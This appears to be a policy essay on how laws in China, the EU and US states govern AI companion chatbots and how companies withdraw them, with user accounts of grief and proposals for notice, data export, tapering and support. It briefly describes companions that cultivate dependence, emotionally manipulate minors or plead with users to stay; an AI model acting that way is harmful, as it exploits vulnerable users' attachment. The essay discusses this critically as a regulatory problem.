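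The Measures also cover the closure of a service, but in little detail. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat records. A provider that ends its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. Because the Measures set no minimum period, a provider could apparently comply by giving a day's notice. Article 10 also requires providers to specify safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its end, but lets providers decide what those requirements are.

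The strictest rules protect children. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Adults may still have virtual partners, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for old people and support for other groups with particular needs.

### What the companies chose

On the day the Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba removed the companion features from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Tencent, which runs the chatbot Yuanbao, also shut down companions, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Users had designed many of these companions, basing them on celebrities, game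 characters, former partners or relatives who had died. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters and other agents by May 2024.

Alibaba shut down Qwen's companions immediately. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, another of its apps, before permanently deleting them on 15 October. But the two apps' servers weren't connected, and users suspected that the transferred characters would not be the ones they knew.

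The published rules didn't require any of these companies to stop offering companions to adults. ByteDance kept offering them through Maoxiang, which is strong evidence that it didn't believe the law had banned them. The rules also didn't require the companies to act so suddenly. The companies had 96 days between publication and enforcement, which they could have used to warn users, help them copy their conversations and let them say goodbye.

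The rules did, however, give companies good reasons to withdraw their companions. The Measures do not apply to an assistant that drops its companions and provides no other continuing emotional interaction. A company that keeps them must file a safety assessment once the assistant has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June. The company must also identify children and ensure that none has a virtual romantic partner, which is difficult when users have written the characters. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed, but the authorities can order a company to stop providing the service. Companies may have seen putting companions in a separate app as the easiest way to protect the main one.

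The companies may not have given their full reasons for closing, and they may have known more than the public about how officials meant to enforce the rules. Still, officials and companies share responsibility for what happened. A broad ban on inducing dependence, with no explanation of how much attachment is too much, makes closure the safest choice for a cautious company. But the companies decided how abruptly to close, and Alibaba's choice was plainly harsher than ByteDance's.

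The right to copy chat records took effect on 15 July, the day Qwen's companions disappeared. It would have helped users more if it had started some months before the restrictions that led companies to withdraw their companions.

### Reported grief and measured harm

Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old student named Li, who had talked to a character called Scaramouche for two years, at times for more than five hours a day. She said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood why regulators and companies acted as they did, but not why the company ended it so bluntly. The Associated Press interviewed Li Linlin, also 24, who cried for days over an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She said it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents". The two may well be the same woman, so their stories shouldn't count as independent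 evidence.

Another user, Chen, had modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. It helped her say things she had held back, but she came to use it compulsively and clung harder to the past. The companion was more attentive than he had been, and she began to value it above her memories of him. Many people would have advised her to stop using it, yet when Doubao closed the feature she was overcome with grief, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a copy of him on another platform. She said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back.

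Closing the companion therefore didn't end Chen's dependence, at least at first; she went looking for a replacement. If she eventually stops looking, she may be better off than if she had kept talking to a copy of her former boyfriend for years, but an interview a few weeks after the closure can't show whether she will.

These accounts are good evidence that some people suffered, but they don't show how many. Reporters who look for grieving users will find them, and are less likely to write about users who simply switched to another app. ABC News describes many complaints on social media. Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others tried to recreate their AI partners by loading old chats elsewhere. None of this measures whether people slept worse, became depressed or saw less of their friends. To find out, researchers would have needed to question users before 15 July and again some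 months later.

People can also grieve a loss without being lastingly harmed by it. Many grieve after leaving a bad marriage, and few would conclude that they should have stayed. Zhao and colleagues found that some people become less lonely without AI, but their participants had volunteered and knew that they would get it back. Li had neither advantage, and she might not recover, since care-home residents declined after students stopped visiting them.

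For some people the loss may be mainly practical. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, said she wasn't very attached to AI but that it had helped when she started her first job and had no friends of her own age in the city. A newcomer like her probably doesn't need a particular character, but she still needs someone to talk to.

Adults can also complain, whether or not the closures harmed them, that other people ended their relationships for their own good without asking them. Li Linlin's remark about parents expresses this complaint. Article 8 makes no exception for an adult who knows the risks and approves of her reliance. Song repeated a common suspicion that the government's real aim is for women to have more babies. That would be worse than paternalism, but the published rules don't mention it. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China often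 regulates before problems arise, and pointed to suicides in the United States by young people who had used AI companions.

### Europe's proposal

The European Union is considering rules that would mainly protect children. The stated aim of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is to shield minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said AI chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

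Article 14 would require providers to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager. The same duties would apply to companions and general chatbots, so a company couldn't avoid them by calling its companion an assistant.

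Providers would have to assess the risks before releasing a companion, although dependence may take months to appear. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message may be harmless, but after a few months the child may turn to the companion before anyone else. The same companion might affect a ten-year-old quite differently from a seventeen-year-old. Larger companies would have to keep monitoring the risks after release. The proposal exempts small companies from this duty, which is odd because they can also run very absorbing companions.

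The most specific rule would, by default, bar a chatbot from using what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. According to the proposal, memory lets a system gather sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But memory can also protect a child, so the proposal allows it where safety requires it. For example, if a child mentions suicide one evening, a chatbot that can't use that conversation the next morning may miss the meaning of her next message.

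That exception is sensible but hard to apply. A provider can't always tell in advance which remarks will matter later, so it may have to store far more than it uses. It's also uncertain how much the limit would reduce dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to how attached people became over a month, but they tested adults, and children may respond differently. The privacy argument for limiting memory doesn't depend on that result.

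The duties would also affect some adults. Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that they would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. If the lonely man refused to prove his age, he might get a companion that forgot him every night. A sixteen-year-old who had confided in the same companion for two years would find that it no longer remembered her on the day the rule took effect. For her, this would be close to the service closing, even though the company was still running it.

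The proposal relies on parents to control younger children's access, which may be asking too much of them. In *interface*'s survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI chatbots at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, rightly cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out companions. She also asks why the proposal would generally bar children under 13 from social media accounts but let them use AI companions under parental supervision.

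### American state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest were due to take effect in 2027. New York added another measure, S9051B, on 28 October. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services.

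Protection against dependence is mostly for minors. Ten of the twelve laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, give minors extra protection. They generally require reasonable measures against features that manipulate minors into using the chatbot more, such as points and rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. In most of these states, a company may therefore have to stop a companion from pleading with a fifteen-year-old to stay, but the same law doesn't stop it from pleading with adults. General consumer law might still protect adults from the worst tactics.

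Connecticut's approach could lead to more closures. Most of the other states ask providers to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since nearly any chatbot is capable of them if a user pushes it hard enough, a cautious company may bar teenagers altogether. That would protect teenagers who haven't started using a companion, but those who already rely on one would need some warning and somebody to talk to, as they would anywhere else.

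### Whether any law requires help in relying less

These laws cover much of the ordered list of provider duties. China's rules forbid manipulating users and cultivating dependence, require warnings, and make it easier to leave. The European proposal and most of the state laws are also meant to prevent dependence, though mainly in children. The laws almost entirely omit the duty to build a user's capacity.

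China's rules come closest to requiring AI companions to foster independence. Article 10, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. A regulator could read "guide" broadly and require a companion to help a lonely man work out what to say to his brother, but a less demanding regulator would probably accept a pop-up advising him to keep healthy boundaries. Providers must also encourage users in extreme distress to seek help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger, but these duties apply only in a crisis, which a lonely user may never have.

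Tobey and colleagues report that Oregon also requires providers to have a further response, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis contacts. This requirement could save lives, but it doesn't help someone who is safe yet can't get through an evening alone.

Legislators have some reason to leave capacity out of these laws. A regulator can check whether an app stops when a user asks it to, but can't easily check whether the user has become better at making friends. A company legally required to reduce reliance might also comply by making its product worse. A more practical law would require companies to offer a tool, such as a plan for using the companion less, that adults are free to ignore.

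### Withdrawals that no such law required

Companies were withdrawing AI companions long before the Chinese rules. Soulmate's users lost theirs in 2023. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the older model, and the company restored it to paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

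These users kept their accounts and old conversations, but a different model now answered them. A programmer may have found the new model better, but someone who had spent a year confiding in GPT-4o may have felt that a stranger had replaced a friend. Laws about closing a service don't obviously cover such a change, but China's Article 10 lists upgrades, along with closure, among the stages for which providers need safety requirements.

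The episode also shows that a company can reverse an abrupt withdrawal. The restoration gave subscribers about six more months with the model, though they could not know how long it would last. A company that plans to retire a model should announce the date while the model is still available, so that people don't assume a temporary restoration is permanent.

Bankruptcy is harder to manage. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and what happened to its users' companions then depended on an auction. A buyer might keep the characters running, change them or close them. The highest bidder could easily be whoever expects to make the most money from users' attachment. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when the sale would break the company's privacy policy, and a court can appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale. These rules help to protect what users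 told their companions, but they don't give users a right to say goodbye to them.

A failing company has little money left for a careful closure, so any duty to provide one has to start earlier. British package-holiday firms pay into a fund that covers bringing customers home if a firm collapses. Companion providers could similarly set aside enough money to keep the service running for a few months and let people save their conversations. Subscribers would bear the cost, but for most of them it would be small.

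### How to withdraw a companion

If a provider of AI companions had to plan for endings as psychologists do, it would owe its users notice, a copy of their data, a chance to reduce their use gradually and help in finding other support. The evidence for each measure is indirect, and stronger for some than for others.

**Notice** is easy to give and lets people prepare. Many users would probably value the chance to say goodbye, as participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues did. But the residents in Schulz's study who could predict or control their visits still declined afterwards, so predictability alone isn't enough. Long notice may even harm someone who spends three months dreading the date. Doubao's users had three months' notice and Qwen's had none, and comparing how the two groups fared would be more useful than any of these studies.

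Offering **data export** respects what people have put into the relationship. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should offer ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. But a transcript isn't enough to rebuild a companion. The user also needs the character's description and a model that behaves similarly, and Li Linlin said that ByteDance's other app wasn't the same. A copy also doesn't always help someone let go, as the other Chen's attempts to recreate her former boyfriend suggest. Providers should therefore offer an export but not press people to use it.

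**Tapering** is the least certain option. The anxious children in Lebowitz's trial improved as their parents gradually withdrew reassurance, but those parents had coaching and stayed in their children's lives. A companion that talked to the lonely man for fifty minutes, then forty, then thirty would still end up leaving him alone. Tapering makes more sense if he sets the pace and uses the freed time to try something else. Someone who would rather stop all at once should be able to.

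**Other support** probably matters most, because many people turn to chatbots when they have lost it. Some of the teenagers studied by Namvarpour and colleagues stopped using Character.AI once they re-engaged with life offline, but the study didn't test whether a company can bring this about. A list of helplines is easy to provide and may be vital for someone in danger, but the man won't find a friend through it. Before closing, the companion could do more by asking him whom he would like to hear from and helping him write the first message.

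Reminders are the easiest measure to write into law, but poorly suited to the problem. The lonely man talks for an hour or so a night and might never see China's two-hour reminder, however dependent he became. Li would see two reminders if she talked for five hours without stopping, but might see none if she spread those hours over the day. Both already know that the companion is an AI, so reminding them of it wouldn't help. A message showing the man how his use had changed over a year would at least give him something to think about.

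Legislators could also treat existing users differently from new ones. A ban on features that induce dependence could apply to new users as soon as it takes effect, while adults who already have companions keep them for a year and receive copies of their conversations and offers of help. Manipulation, such as begging users to stay, should stop immediately for everyone because no user needs it. The European proposal is not yet law, so legislators could still add such a transition for the teenagers whose companions would otherwise lose their memory of them overnight.
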